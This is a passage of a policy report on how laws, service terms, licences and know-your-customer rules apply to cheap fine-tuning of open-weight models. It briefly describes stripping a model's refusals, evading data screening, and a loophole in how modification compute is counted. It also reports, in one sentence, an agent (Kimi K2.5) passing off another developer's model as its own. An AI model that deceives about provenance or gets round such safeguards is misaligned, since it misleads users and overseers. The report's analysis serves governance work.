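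The expensive duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The broad reading would therefore mainly affect large companies outside the AI industry, like Airbnb. Curl worries that the narrow reading could let application companies such as Cursor and Harvey offer models near the frontier with little oversight, because another developer paid for the pretraining.

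California will soon have a chance to clear this up. Its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It must consider how early and how easily people can tell whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Curl writes that the department can change the definition itself, but the statute only lets it make recommendations to the legislature. New York has more flexibility because its law gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

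### Several modifiers in a row

Several people often modify the same model in turn on public hubs. The European guidelines compare "the training compute used for the modification" with that of the original model, but have no rule for adding up modifications by different people. If three strangers each add 30% of the original compute, the new training totals 90% of the original, yet none of the three becomes a provider.

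The cumulative compute total for systemic risk, by contrast, carries over from one modifier to the next. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and three modifiers in turn add 10²⁴ each. The final model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk. But each modifier added at most an eighth of the compute already used, so under the one-third rule none of them has to notify the Commission, and the original provider may not know that the later versions exist.

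This gap is real but expensive to use, since 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million to $1.7 million at half an H100's top speed and the rental prices above. Adding up the compute of cheap jobs would make no difference. If all of the roughly 170,000 public Qwen derivatives came from twenty-minute T4 jobs, run one after another on the same 600-million-parameter model, they would total 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of the amount that makes one modifier a provider.

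New York and Illinois laws define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so partners could not avoid a compute threshold by dividing a large training run among themselves. But strangers who download each other's work from a hub are hardly acting in concert, so each would probably count separately.

### Who answers for a change below the threshold

In Europe, if the base model has systemic risk, its provider remains responsible for assessing and reducing that risk. The Commission justifies moving duties to those who make large modifications by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including the removal of refusals. A provider could try to do this through worst-case fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

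If the base model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP and the Commission has not designated it as having systemic risk, nobody has to assess systemic risk. The developer of a free open model must have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the model's training data. Someone who fine-tunes that model for thirty cents has no obligations under this part of the Act, though separate duties apply to high-risk uses such as screening job applicants.

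The American laws also leave most of the responsibility with the upstream developer, but only for disasters. Deploying a frontier model includes making it available for others to modify, so a large developer that releases open weights should include later modifications in its assessment of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model fine-tuned to write scam messages would almost never meet that definition. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

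The bill also required developers to publish a new report for a substantially modified model. *More on SB 53* noted that it did not specify whether this included modifications by strangers, whom the developer may be unable to identify, and proposed adding a sentence to exclude such modifications. The enacted law has no such sentence, but it requires the report when a developer deploys the modified version, and a developer does not deploy a version that a stranger uploads.

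### Thresholds as a first filter

The case for thresholds is mainly administrative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, accepts that thresholds are imperfect because most risks rise gradually while a threshold is a sharp line. It describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that even the largest developers do frontier training runs only once or twice a year, which keeps the regulatory burden low.

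If every fine-tune of a general-purpose model had made its author a provider, the Commission could have faced hundreds of thousands of copyright policies from students and dental practices. Nearly all would have covered harmless models, and the few dangerous models would have been no easier to find. The Stack reported that when the Commission published its guidelines, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be. A year later, Hugging Face alone had 2.96 million public models.

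Critics respond that compute no longer separates powerful models from the rest. *Beyond Training* lists four methods identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos for reaching frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or give a model much more computing time to answer. Distillation has a similar effect, and Curl suggests counting the teacher model's compute, though he concedes it would be hard to trace. New York, by contrast, has dropped its distillation rule.

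Enforcement is also weak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the existing regimes rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them or finding undisclosed runs. A training run on thousands of chips is hard to hide from the cloud company that hosts it, but a run on one chip looks like ordinary customer use.

Lowering the threshold far enough to stop harmful campaigns would also stop a great deal of normal research and business. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several of these campaigns with that needed for ordinary work, such as transcribing calls, detecting spam, predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems. Someone could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content with the compute of a single academic experiment.

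Even people who want to restrict AI development severely have not proposed limits that low. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) collects the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements. Only one, by Scher, gives a figure for training after pretraining, which it would ban above 10²³ FLOP. The table compares the various limits with the ten-hour H100 job, assuming that only the modifier's own compute counts:

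| Rule | Level for a modification | Ten-hour H100 jobs needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU, base without systemic risk, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | about 940 |
| Scher's treaty proposal | 10²³ | about 2,800 |
| EU, base with systemic risk, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 94,000 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ | about 840,000 |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, narrow reading | 10²⁶ | about 2.8 million |

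Training compute remains a reasonable way to choose which base models deserve close study. For small fine-tunes, no compute threshold would separate harmful runs from harmless ones, because both can use exactly the same compute, as Schreiber and Goldstein's pairs of adapters did. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

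### Regulating companies instead of models

Some critics of compute thresholds would regulate companies instead of models. Under this entity-based approach, a law would apply to a developer because of its size, its spending on AI research or the nature of its business, and would cover everything it builds. The developer could not avoid the law by distilling a smaller model or by having a model compute for longer when it is used, and no one would have to decide whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is a new model.

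SB 53 already combines both methods, since its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Curl would go further by counting the base model's compute in full but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft and exclude Airbnb. Officials would have to define "substantial", and Curl admits his approach has its own ambiguities. Cursor, which builds programming tools on other companies' models, would be a difficult case.

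Revenue is a cruder test. *More on SB 53* notes that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. It also argues that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is no safer when a small start-up trains it. A start-up that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run may have had almost no revenue the year before.

Entity-based rules suit the largest developers better than they suit cheap fine-tuning. A person who pays thirty cents to fine-tune a model has no AI business that a law could use to identify them, and a law that covered everyone who fine-tunes would bring back the burden that thresholds were meant to avoid. Entity-based rules could instead cover the larger companies that small modifiers depend on, such as the services that run their training jobs and the hubs that publish the results, but the American state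 laws don't use them that way. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the RAISE Act as placing no frontier developer duties on a company that only hosts other developers' models, even if it hosts millions.

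## Terms of fine-tuning services and open-weight licences

A company can impose rules on fine-tuning even where no law does. A fine-tuning service, which runs training jobs for customers on its own hardware, can refuse a customer or a dataset. A developer that publishes a model's weights can attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Services can check even small training runs because every job runs on their machines, but their contracts usually permit such checks without requiring them. A licence still applies after someone downloads the weights, but by then the developer usually can't see how the model is used.

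### What a fine-tuning service can see

OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* includes the record of an example job, which shows how much information a provider has about each job. The record lists the customer's organisation, the base model, the training file, the method and settings, the number of tokens, the start and finish times (about 15 minutes apart) and the name of the new model. OpenAI also holds the training file, so an employee or a program can read every example the customer supplied.

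Some fine-tuning files are short enough for a person to read in one sitting. OpenAI accepts a file with only ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Together AI accepts files of up to 100 GB (*Data preparation*). At about four characters per token, that is about 25 billion tokens, which only software could review.

Hugging Face Jobs, the service used for the thirty-cent fine-tune, shows the company less clearly what a customer is doing. The customer's command might train a model, answer questions with an existing one or process a dataset. Hugging Face knows the account, the hardware and the running time, but someone would have to examine the command and the files to learn what the job does.

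After training, a service can put test questions to the model. If the customer runs the model on the service's machines, the service can also see what people ask and how the model answers. One of OpenAI's interfaces stores answers for 30 days by default. Together AI lets customers choose "zero data retention", which means it keeps their data and the model's answers only as long as it needs to process each request. Someone who investigates a fraud two months later may find no records left at either company.

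A fine-tuning service can no longer monitor a model once the customer downloads the weights, which Together AI offers as an alternative to hosting. A small adapter takes seconds to copy, and the service can't test or delete the copy. If the service later learns that the model writes scam messages, it can close the account, but the scammer keeps the model. Only checks made before the download can therefore prevent misuse. OpenAI does not hand over the weights of customers' tuned models, so it can switch one off at any time.

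### Tinker's terms

Thinking Machines, the company that tested how well adapters match full fine-tuning, opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to the general public in December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025), Tinker trains only adapters and handles models as large as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Customers write a fairly simple script, and Tinker divides the work among many chips, a job that otherwise takes specialised engineers.

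Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), dated January 10, give the company the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor how customers use Tinker and what they upload, by software or by hand. The company also has the right, but not the obligation, to remove customers' content. It can suspend an account immediately if it reasonably concludes that the customer's activity creates a security risk, might be fraudulent, could expose someone to liability or breaks the acceptable-use policy.

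Legal caution probably explains why providers don't commit to checking every fine-tuning job. A company that did would invite claims over the ones it missed. Customers also want privacy. Thinking Machines promises not to train its own models on their data, and some businesses would object to the company's employees reading that data.

The acceptable-use policy bans fraud, spam, hatred, violence and anything else the company decides is harmful or objectionable. Customers also promise not to develop a model that breaks the law. Some of the bans protect the company more than the public. Customers may not upload health information, so a dental practice that trained a harmless model on its patients' emails could easily break the rules. Together AI also forbids medical information "of any nature". A set of invented scam emails contains no patient data, and although it breaks the rule against fraud,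 someone has to notice that it does.

The policy also bans bots that send more requests than a person could with a web browser, but it exempts the API. Coding agents use the API, so the ban hardly affects them. The terms make the customer solely responsible for all activity on the account, even if an agent trains on data it had no right to use or passes off another developer's model as its own, as Kimi K2.5 did in Rank and colleagues' tests. The customer must also cover the company's losses if anyone sues over the fine-tuned model, though the company could recover little from an anonymous customer with no money.

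When a contract ends, Thinking Machines tries to keep the customer's data and weights available for another 30 days. It makes no such offer to customers it has expelled for breaking the rules. They may therefore lose any weights they have not already downloaded from Tinker.

### Together AI and Hugging Face

Under its May 2026 terms, Together AI also "may monitor" use and can suspend a customer who breaks the terms or poses a credible risk of harm. It accepts users aged 13 and over, but those too young to accept the terms themselves need a parent's agreement.

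Together AI's customer guide describes its checks on training files in detail. Software on the customer's computer checks that the text encoding is correct, each line is valid, and the file has enough examples and isn't too big. Together AI's server then checks the structure, such as whether the speakers in a conversation take turns. None of these checks covers the content of the examples. The company may also run unpublished checks, which its terms would allow.

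Hugging Face opens its Jobs service to any user or organisation with a positive credit balance, according to its *Pricing and Billing*. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) require account holders to be at least 13 and to give an email address, a username and a full name. The company can remove content whenever it has a concern and can close an account without giving a reason. Its content policy, as quoted in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, explicitly bans phishing and scams. But to enforce that ban, the company would first have to discover that a model was for scams, and few people see private models.

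Both companies encourage customers to use agents. Hugging Face lists AI agents among the intended users of Jobs, and Together AI publishes *together-fine-tuning*, a skill that helps coding agents use its service.

Low prices make it impractical for people to review every fine-tuning job, so a service that wanted to check them all would have to rely on software. By August 2026, Hugging Face charged $0.40 an hour for its smallest T4 machine, so a twenty-minute job cost about 13 cents. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs $5, almost 40 times as much.

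### Screening at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's software checks each job twice. The first check covers the training file, and OpenAI refuses files that it considers unsafe. Developers have complained on the company's forum that OpenAI doesn't explain these refusals. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, one insisted that the rejected data were clean and complied with every policy. Another reported in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* that OpenAI had refused a file even though its public moderation tool flagged hardly any of the examples. Only the developers and OpenAI have seen the data, so these posts don't establish how often the screening is wrong. When it is wrong, an honest customer can lose the work of preparing a dataset and not know what to fix.

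The second check comes after training. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass mark, and if too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories caused the problem. If a business's harmless data had accidentally weakened the model's refusals, this check could alert the business before its customers noticed.

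None of the 13 categories specifically covers fraud or malicious code, although the one on illegal acts may include some of both. A model that deceives its users or writes insecure code might also pass, because the categories mostly concern offensive or dangerous content. Betley and colleagues could question their misaligned version of GPT-4o at length, so whatever checks OpenAI ran at the time had let it through. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) reports that customers can also evade data screening.

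Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud, described a similar pair of checks in March 2025. Its software first scans the training data for harmful content. If any of it exceeds a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories it found, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't charge for the job. Microsoft then tests the finished model before the customer can use it.

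| Service | Check of the training data | Test of the finished model | Can the customer take the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | The company may review it but need not | None in its terms | Yes, for the open models it lists |
| Together AI | Format only, in its published guide | None in its terms | Yes |
| Hugging Face Jobs | None in its terms | None in its terms | Yes |
| OpenAI | Automatic | Automatic, in 13 categories | No |
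| Microsoft | Automatic | Automatic | No, for OpenAI's closed models |

The two companies with published content checks are the two that keep the weights. They have more reason to check, because customers can get their closed models only from them or their partners, and misuse could weaken the developer's own safeguards. A company that fine-tunes public weights has less reason, because a customer it turns away can do the same job elsewhere. As a result, fine-tuned open-weight models get the fewest checks, even though they will soon be out of anyone's control.

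The account rules differ less. OpenAI's *Business terms*, much like Tinker's, require accurate and up-to-date account information, but none of these sign-up rules amounts to identity verification.

| Service | To open an account | Main prohibitions | Retention | Automated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Accurate details; no customers under sanctions | Fraud, hate, violence, spam, sensitive personal data | As long as the service or the law requires | Must use the programming interface |
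| Together AI | Age 13 or over; email and billing details | Crime, pornography, material harmful to minors, medical and financial data | Customers can opt out of storage | Publishes a fine-tuning skill for them |
| Hugging Face | Age 13 or over; email and full name; credit to run Jobs | Illegal or deceptive content, sexual content without consent | Aims to delete an account's content within 90 days of closure | Names them as intended users |
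| OpenAI | Accurate details; fine-tuning closed to new customers | Includes hate, harassment and illicit advice | Answers kept 30 days by default in one interface | Can create jobs through the programming interface |

### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it also stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

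Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, eight days after it accepts the last new fine-tuning jobs. A business whose software depends on one of these models must replace it by then, unless it can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI.

OpenAI's stated reason for shutting down self-serve fine-tuning is commercial. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". The company therefore saw less need for fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention safety. OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses in 2025. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*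 guessed that the company might be saving money.

Others in the industry agree that demand has changed. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, thinks fine-tuning works but costs too much and takes too long compared with better prompts and tools. According to Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring software, a few companies with their own machine-learning teams are training models more than ever, while everyone else is improving the software around the model. This change in demand fits the businesses Voss describes better than it fits the public hubs, where the number of derivatives kept rising throughout 2026.

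The closure could send customers to services with less screening, depending on what they do next. Customers who switch to prompts no longer need a training job. Sawers lists two other services for fine-tuning closed models, Google's for Gemini and Amazon's for Anthropic's Claude. In early 2026, months before the announcement, Microsoft invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and existing code to its own service, and promised to keep tuned versions of GPT-4o running until the end of March 2027. It reported that hundreds of customers had already put trillions of tokens through such models on its service. Customers who accepted the invitation would still be with a company that screens data and tests models.

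A customer who moves to an open model would probably face fewer checks. The price and the freedom to keep the weights are good reasons to move, and so is having a dataset rejected by OpenAI without explanation. But Microsoft's offer and Sawers's list show only where customers could go, not how many went to each service, so we can't tell from them whether screening has declined overall.

The effect on deliberate misuse is probably small, because removing an open model's refusals is already cheap. The closure also removes a risk, since customers can use services of this kind to strip the safeguards from closed models too. Accidental harm is more of a concern. A business that moves from GPT-4.1 to an open model loses an automatic test for weakened refusals, and may not know to run one itself.

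### What open-weight licences allow

A licence sets the conditions on which a developer lets other people use its weights, and a permissive licence sets few. Apache 2.0, a common software licence, lets anyone use, modify and republish a model, mainly on condition that they keep the legal notices and mark their changes. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* gives it as an example of a licence without use restrictions. Alibaba released Qwen3-0.6B under this licence. Someone who fine-tuned that model to write scams would break criminal law, but Alibaba would have no licence term to rely on.

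Other developers list forbidden uses. In 2024 Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which published the weights of their main models. Their lists varied greatly in length. The policy for Falcon 180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, mainly forbade harming minors, harassment and disinformation, while Stability AI had more than 45 separate prohibitions. Meta's custom licence for Llama banned using the models for terrorism, hateful activities and unqualified medical or legal advice.

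Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, published in July 2026, forbids using the company's weights for scams, phishing, malicious code, mass-casualty weapons and the impersonation of real people. It also forbids removing the model's safeguards, but apparently only for the sake of another prohibited use. Businesses that build on the model must tell their users about its known limitations.

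Some policies also restrict what people may do with a model's outputs. Klyman found that Anthropic, Adobe and others forbade customers to train other models on them. A user whose coding agent writes the training examples itself may therefore break the rules of the company that made the agent. Thinking Machines and Together AI also forbid customers to use their services to develop competing products.

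### Whether the restrictions reach derivatives

A restriction is of little use if it disappears as soon as someone fine-tunes the model. Thinking Machines addresses this by defining its "Model Materials" to include "any modified version", which would seem to cover fine-tunes, quantized copies and merges. Anyone who offers the model to others through a product is responsible for what those users do. Meta's Llama licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the licence. Apache 2.0 has no use restrictions to pass on, but a fine-tuner may add their own.

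Whether the next user learns of the restrictions depends partly on the type of derivative. Someone who uses an adapter normally has to download the base model too, and will probably come across the original licence. A full fine-tune or a merge doesn't need a separate download of the base model, so if its uploader leaves out the licence or enters a different one, the next user may never see the original terms. In the thirty-cent job, the plan the agent shows the user doesn't include a licence.

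Hugging Face's terms forbid users from removing the reference to a standard licence from somebody else's work. A researcher could estimate how often users break this rule by comparing each derivative's declared licence with that of its base model. The comparison would miss derivatives whose makers left the base-model field empty, and these may well be the most likely to have had the licence reference removed.

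### Who can enforce a licence

The developer that wrote the licence is mainly responsible for enforcing it. It can claim breach of contract only against someone who accepted the terms, and a court might not bind someone who downloaded a derivative model from a stranger and never saw the terms. If copyright protects model weights, the developer can also pursue anyone who copies them without permission. Lawyers disagree about whether it does, because a training program sets the weights and copyright normally requires a human author.

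The model's developer must also find out about the violation, and other companies have most of the evidence. The fine-tuning service can see the job, but Thinking Machines says in Tinker's terms that it is not a party to the licences of other developers' models. Together AI likewise leaves compliance to the customer. Alibaba or Meta would have grounds to object to a fine-tune that broke their conditions, but neither can see jobs on Together AI's machines. If the tuned model appears on a public hub, the developer can complain to the hub. Hugging Face, for example, accepts copyright notices.

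Klyman reported in 2024 that nobody had tested whether one well-known family of restricted licences could be legally enforced, and that few people were responsible for enforcing them. Developers of closed models had more power over their users but revealed little about how they used it. Only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they took enforcement action. The EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose their use policies to regulators and to companies that build on their models, but not to enforce those policies.

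Klyman still expects restrictions to do some good, because most companies and individuals mean no harm and will follow a clear rule. A bank's lawyers, for example, will read the licence of a model the bank wants to fine-tune and may reject a forbidden use. Restrictions can also discourage useful work. Of seven major developers with such policies, none fully exempted independent safety researchers, who sometimes need to make a model misbehave to study it. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for that protection.

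## Know-your-customer checks for fine-tuning

A fine-tuning service can ban a customer who trains a model to write scams, but the customer can usually open another account with just an email address and a means of payment. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to verify its customers' identities, would make that harder. Banks have followed such rules for decades. Since 2023, researchers and American officials have tried to adapt them to companies that rent out computing power, mostly with very large training runs or Chinese companies in mind.

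### From banks to fine-tuning services

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the banking rules. An American bank must collect and verify a new customer's details. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank then assesses each customer's risk, investigates riskier customers more thoroughly, monitors accounts, and reports suspicious activity to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit.

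| Step | At a bank | At a fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Name, address, owners of a company | The same, plus the internet addresses that the customer uses |
| Verify | Compare the details with a passport or company register | The same |
| Assess risk | Type of business, country, source of money | Base model, subject of the training data, stated purpose |
| Monitor | Payments that don't fit the customer's business | Training files, tests of finished models, use of hosted models |
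| Report | To FinCEN | No equivalent office |

A fine-tuning service can check a customer's passport the same way a bank does. Banks' methods for assessing risk and monitoring customers are harder to copy. A bank knows that a corner shop shouldn't deposit a million dollars in cash, but a fine-tuning service can't tell that a model is meant for scams from the size of the job or the way the customer pays. It would have to look at the training data or test the model, as OpenAI and Microsoft do.

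The banking rules have a mixed record. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. Some split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 daily reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring that is now a crime. Compliance is also expensive, costing financial institutions in the United States an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

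### Egan and Heim's scheme for large training runs

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to impose similar duties on compute providers, mainly cloud companies. The full checks would apply only to customers using about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. They cited an estimate of $50 million for that training run, more than 150 million times the price of a thirty-cent fine-tuning job.

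A customer approaching the threshold would have to name its directors and owners, supply identity documents and explain broadly what the computing was for. The provider would check these details against government registers and report customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as companies with strong links to a country of concern. It could track the customer's total computing use from billed chip-hours, without looking at any code or data, and send warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off access.

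Egan and Heim expected customers to fall into two groups, a few far above the threshold and nearly everyone else far below it. Their main worry about evasion was structuring, in which a developer splits a large run among several accounts or cloud companies. They suggested that providers compare customer records using cryptographic methods that reveal only the matches, though American competition law might restrict such sharing. Someone who fine-tunes a small model has no need to split the run because the whole job is already below the threshold.

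They deliberately left out small models. They acknowledged that some less advanced models already raised concerns about chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but argued that monitoring all AI training would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They also suggested adding a lighter identity check for all cloud accounts, based on an executive order Donald Trump signed in January 2021. This check would cover a cheap fine-tune if the customer ran it on a cloud account, but they said little about what it should involve.

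### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The US Department of Commerce proposed a version of that lighter check in January 2024, mainly to stop hackers. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* explains that Chinese and Russian hackers rent American servers so that their attacks appear to come from inside the country, where the National Security Agency may not monitor networks. When investigators get close, the hackers move to another provider.

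In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out two duties. Under one, American cloud providers would collect the name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses of every customer, including those on free trials. They would then verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using any method that gave them a "reasonable belief" about who these people were. They would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

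Americans would have to give their details, but the provider would not have to verify them. This weakens the check considerably, since a foreign customer might claim to be American. The Bureau asked for comments on whether the required details would be enough to tell foreign customers from others.

It is also unclear which fine-tuning services the rule would cover. It applies to "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. Hugging Face Jobs, which accepts almost any command, would probably qualify. OpenAI's service probably would not, because customers upload examples and OpenAI runs its own training software. Tinker is somewhere in between. If a fine-tuning company rents its chips from a larger cloud provider, the provider would have to identify the company, but the rule might not require anyone to identify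 the company's own customers unless the company counts as a reseller.

The other duty would have required cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks. The Bureau's definition of training included fine-tuning, but the duty applied only if the model met technical conditions that the department would publish later, possibly including the compute used in pretraining. A short fine-tune of a very large open model might therefore have been reportable, though a fine-tune of Qwen3-0.6B almost certainly would not have been.

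Neither duty is in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a tracker entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's 2026 summary of the department's planned trade rules, doesn't list it as pending or withdrawn, though the department may not class it as a trade rule. According to a March 2026 presidential notice on GovInfo, the government's document service, Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reports in January 2025. But the notice still lists the 2021 order behind the identity checks among the measures against foreign cyberattacks, so the department could revive those checks without a new law.

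### Controls on remote access to chips

Since then, the US government has focused on Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. The Bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy American chips and rent them to a customer in Shanghai.

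The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, including negligent access. It would let the Bureau require licences for such access and decide which chips, countries and customers to cover. At the end of July the bill was still awaiting a Senate vote, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) said it might pass as part of the annual defence bill. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

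Two congressmen introduced a second bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It is closer to the reporting step in banking. It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Department of Commerce but would not require them to, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

In November the Bureau issued a rule without waiting for Congress. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing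 power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on November 19. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A fine-tuning job on one H100 falls far below the threshold, but the operator of a large data centre may have to count even small Chinese customers towards its total. The rule gives operators a reason to find out where their corporate customers are based, but it does not require them to verify the identity of an individual who pays by credit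 card.

| Proposal or rule | Whom it binds | Trigger | Status | A thirty-cent fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, full checks | Compute providers | Compute on the scale of GPT-4 | Research proposal | Missed |
| Egan and Heim, lighter check | Cloud providers | Any account | Research proposal | Covered on a cloud account |
| Commerce 2024, identity checks | US cloud providers and resellers | Any account, but verification only for foreigners | Proposed, not in force | Covered on some services |
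| Commerce 2024, AI reports | US cloud providers | Foreign customer trains a large model | Underlying order revoked | Missed |
| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on later regulations | Remote use of controlled items by foreigners | Before the Senate in July 2026 | Depends on later regulations |
| Cloud Security Act | Nobody; reporting is voluntary | Suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Introduced June 2026 | Missed unless the provider is suspicious |
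| November 2026 chip rule | Exporters of chips and data centres | About 760 H100s' worth of service to companies from listed countries | In force | Missed in nearly all cases |

### Checks triggered by the subject of the data

None of these measures was designed for fine-tuning services, and none depends on what a customer wants to teach a model. A narrower rule could require identity checks only for customers whose training data covers dangerous biology or hacking. A service could run a filter like O'Brien and colleagues' on each training file and ask the customer for identification only if the filter flagged enough of the file.

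Most customers would not notice such a rule. A dental practice or a newspaper would train its model as before, while a person with 10,000 documents on pathogens would have to show a passport and perhaps name a laboratory. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the rule would require the service to read every customer's data. It would also miss some of the most likely misuse, because data that teaches a model to stop refusing requests need not mention biology, and a file of scam emails might look like ordinary business correspondence.

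A rule strict enough to catch hackers would also flag many ordinary programmers, because attacking and repairing programs take much the same skills. If the rule flags an honest programmer, an identity check is milder than a refusal, since the programmer loses a few minutes but can still train the model.

### The cost of a check

Suppose an automated check of a customer's identity document and photograph costs $2. If the customer runs a single 13-cent job on Hugging Face's smallest T4 machine and never returns, the check costs 15 times as much as the training.

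The cost falls quickly if the service checks each account only once:

cost per job = price of the check / number of jobs

For a customer who runs 1,000 jobs, a single $2 check adds a fifth of a cent to each. Repeating the check before every job would cost $2,000, compared with about $133 for the training itself. For larger jobs, the cost is manageable even when a customer runs only one, since the check adds between 5% and 13% to a full run that costs $15 to $40.

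Human checks would be far more expensive. For the 2024 rule, the Bureau estimated the cost by multiplying the number of new accounts by the hours an operations manager would spend on each and by twice the manager's wage, to cover benefits and overheads. If the doubled wage is $100 an hour and each account takes half an hour, a check costs $50, the same as 375 of the 13-cent jobs. A service with many small customers would have to automate nearly all of its checks and have staff review only the doubtful cases.

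The Bureau asked for comments on whether customers should be able to use their accounts before verification was complete. A fine-tuning service could let anyone train and try out a model on the service's machines, then check identity when the customer asks to download the weights. Many experiments never get that far, so the service would pay for fewer checks and still know who had taken a model out of its control.

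### When an AI agent is the customer

When an agent works through a user's access token, as in the Hugging Face example, the user is the customer and would go through a KYC check once, when opening the account. The agent could then run a thousand jobs without another check. This is convenient for honest users, but an identity check doesn't establish whether the user knows what the agent is doing.

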